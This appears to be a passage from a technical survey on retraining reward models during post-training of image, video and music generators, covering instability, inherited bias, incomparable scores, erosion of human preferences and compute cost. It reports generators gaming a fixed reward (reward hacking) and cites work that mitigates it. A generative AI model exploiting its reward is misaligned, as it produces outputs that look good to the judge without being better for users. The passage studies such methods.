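*CoRe* (2026) tracked the gap between the average scores of generated and real videos. The gap grew under a fixed reward but stayed near zero when the reward model's head was updated five to ten times per generator step. The growth is clear evidence of a problem with the fixed reward. The near-zero gap is weaker evidence that the updated reward works, because recalibrating the head can close the gap even if the videos don't improve.

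### The costs of a judge that changes

Retraining the evaluator gives the generator a moving target, which can make training unstable. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports this problem with a discriminator trained alongside a music model. Its remedy was to update the discriminator once for every five updates of the music model at first, and later only when the model's average score from the discriminator passed a threshold. Adv-GRPO's DINOv2 version and CoRe instead update the evaluator several times for each generator update. They train only a small part of the evaluator, whereas the music discriminator was trained as a complete network, so probably no single ratio suits every method. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, a tenfold increase in the generator's learning rate made training collapse.

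The reference images partly replace human preferences. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator adopted that style. As few as 200 references gave about the same DINO similarity as the full set. The generator would also pick up biases from the references. If Qwen-Image draws nearly all its nurses as women, a judge trained on its pictures will push another generator to do the same. Using real photographs would avoid copying another model's faults but would introduce the biases of whoever collected them.

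Scores from different stages of training are no longer comparable. Generated images might score 0.6 early on and 0.5 later because they got worse or because the retrained evaluator scores the same images lower. In the ideal case above, D\* ends at 0.5 for every image, so even perfect training wouldn't produce a rising score. Flow-GRPO's update is less affected because it compares images within a group, all scored by the same version of the evaluator. But measuring progress still requires a held-out evaluator.

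Retraining a reward model may also erase the human preferences it has learned. The loss L_R uses only the labels "reference" and "generated", not human comparisons, so PickScore could lower it by detecting some trace of Qwen-Image that has nothing to do with quality. Training only two layers at a low learning rate limits the damage, but Mao and colleagues report no test of whether the updated PickScore still matches users' choices. CoRe addresses this risk more directly by continuing to train its reward model to rank preferred real videos above dispreferred ones. It also pulls the generator's features towards those of preferred videos, because videos with equal scores can differ in quality.

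Retraining the evaluator takes extra computation, but it can correct faults that nobody has named in advance, whereas ArtifactReward needed about 200 labelled examples of one kind of fault. It is unclear whether this benefit justifies the extra computation, because none of these studies compares a fixed evaluator with an updated one at equal total compute. The closest tests match the number of training steps or the final score, and they leave out the computation needed to update the evaluator and generate the reference images.
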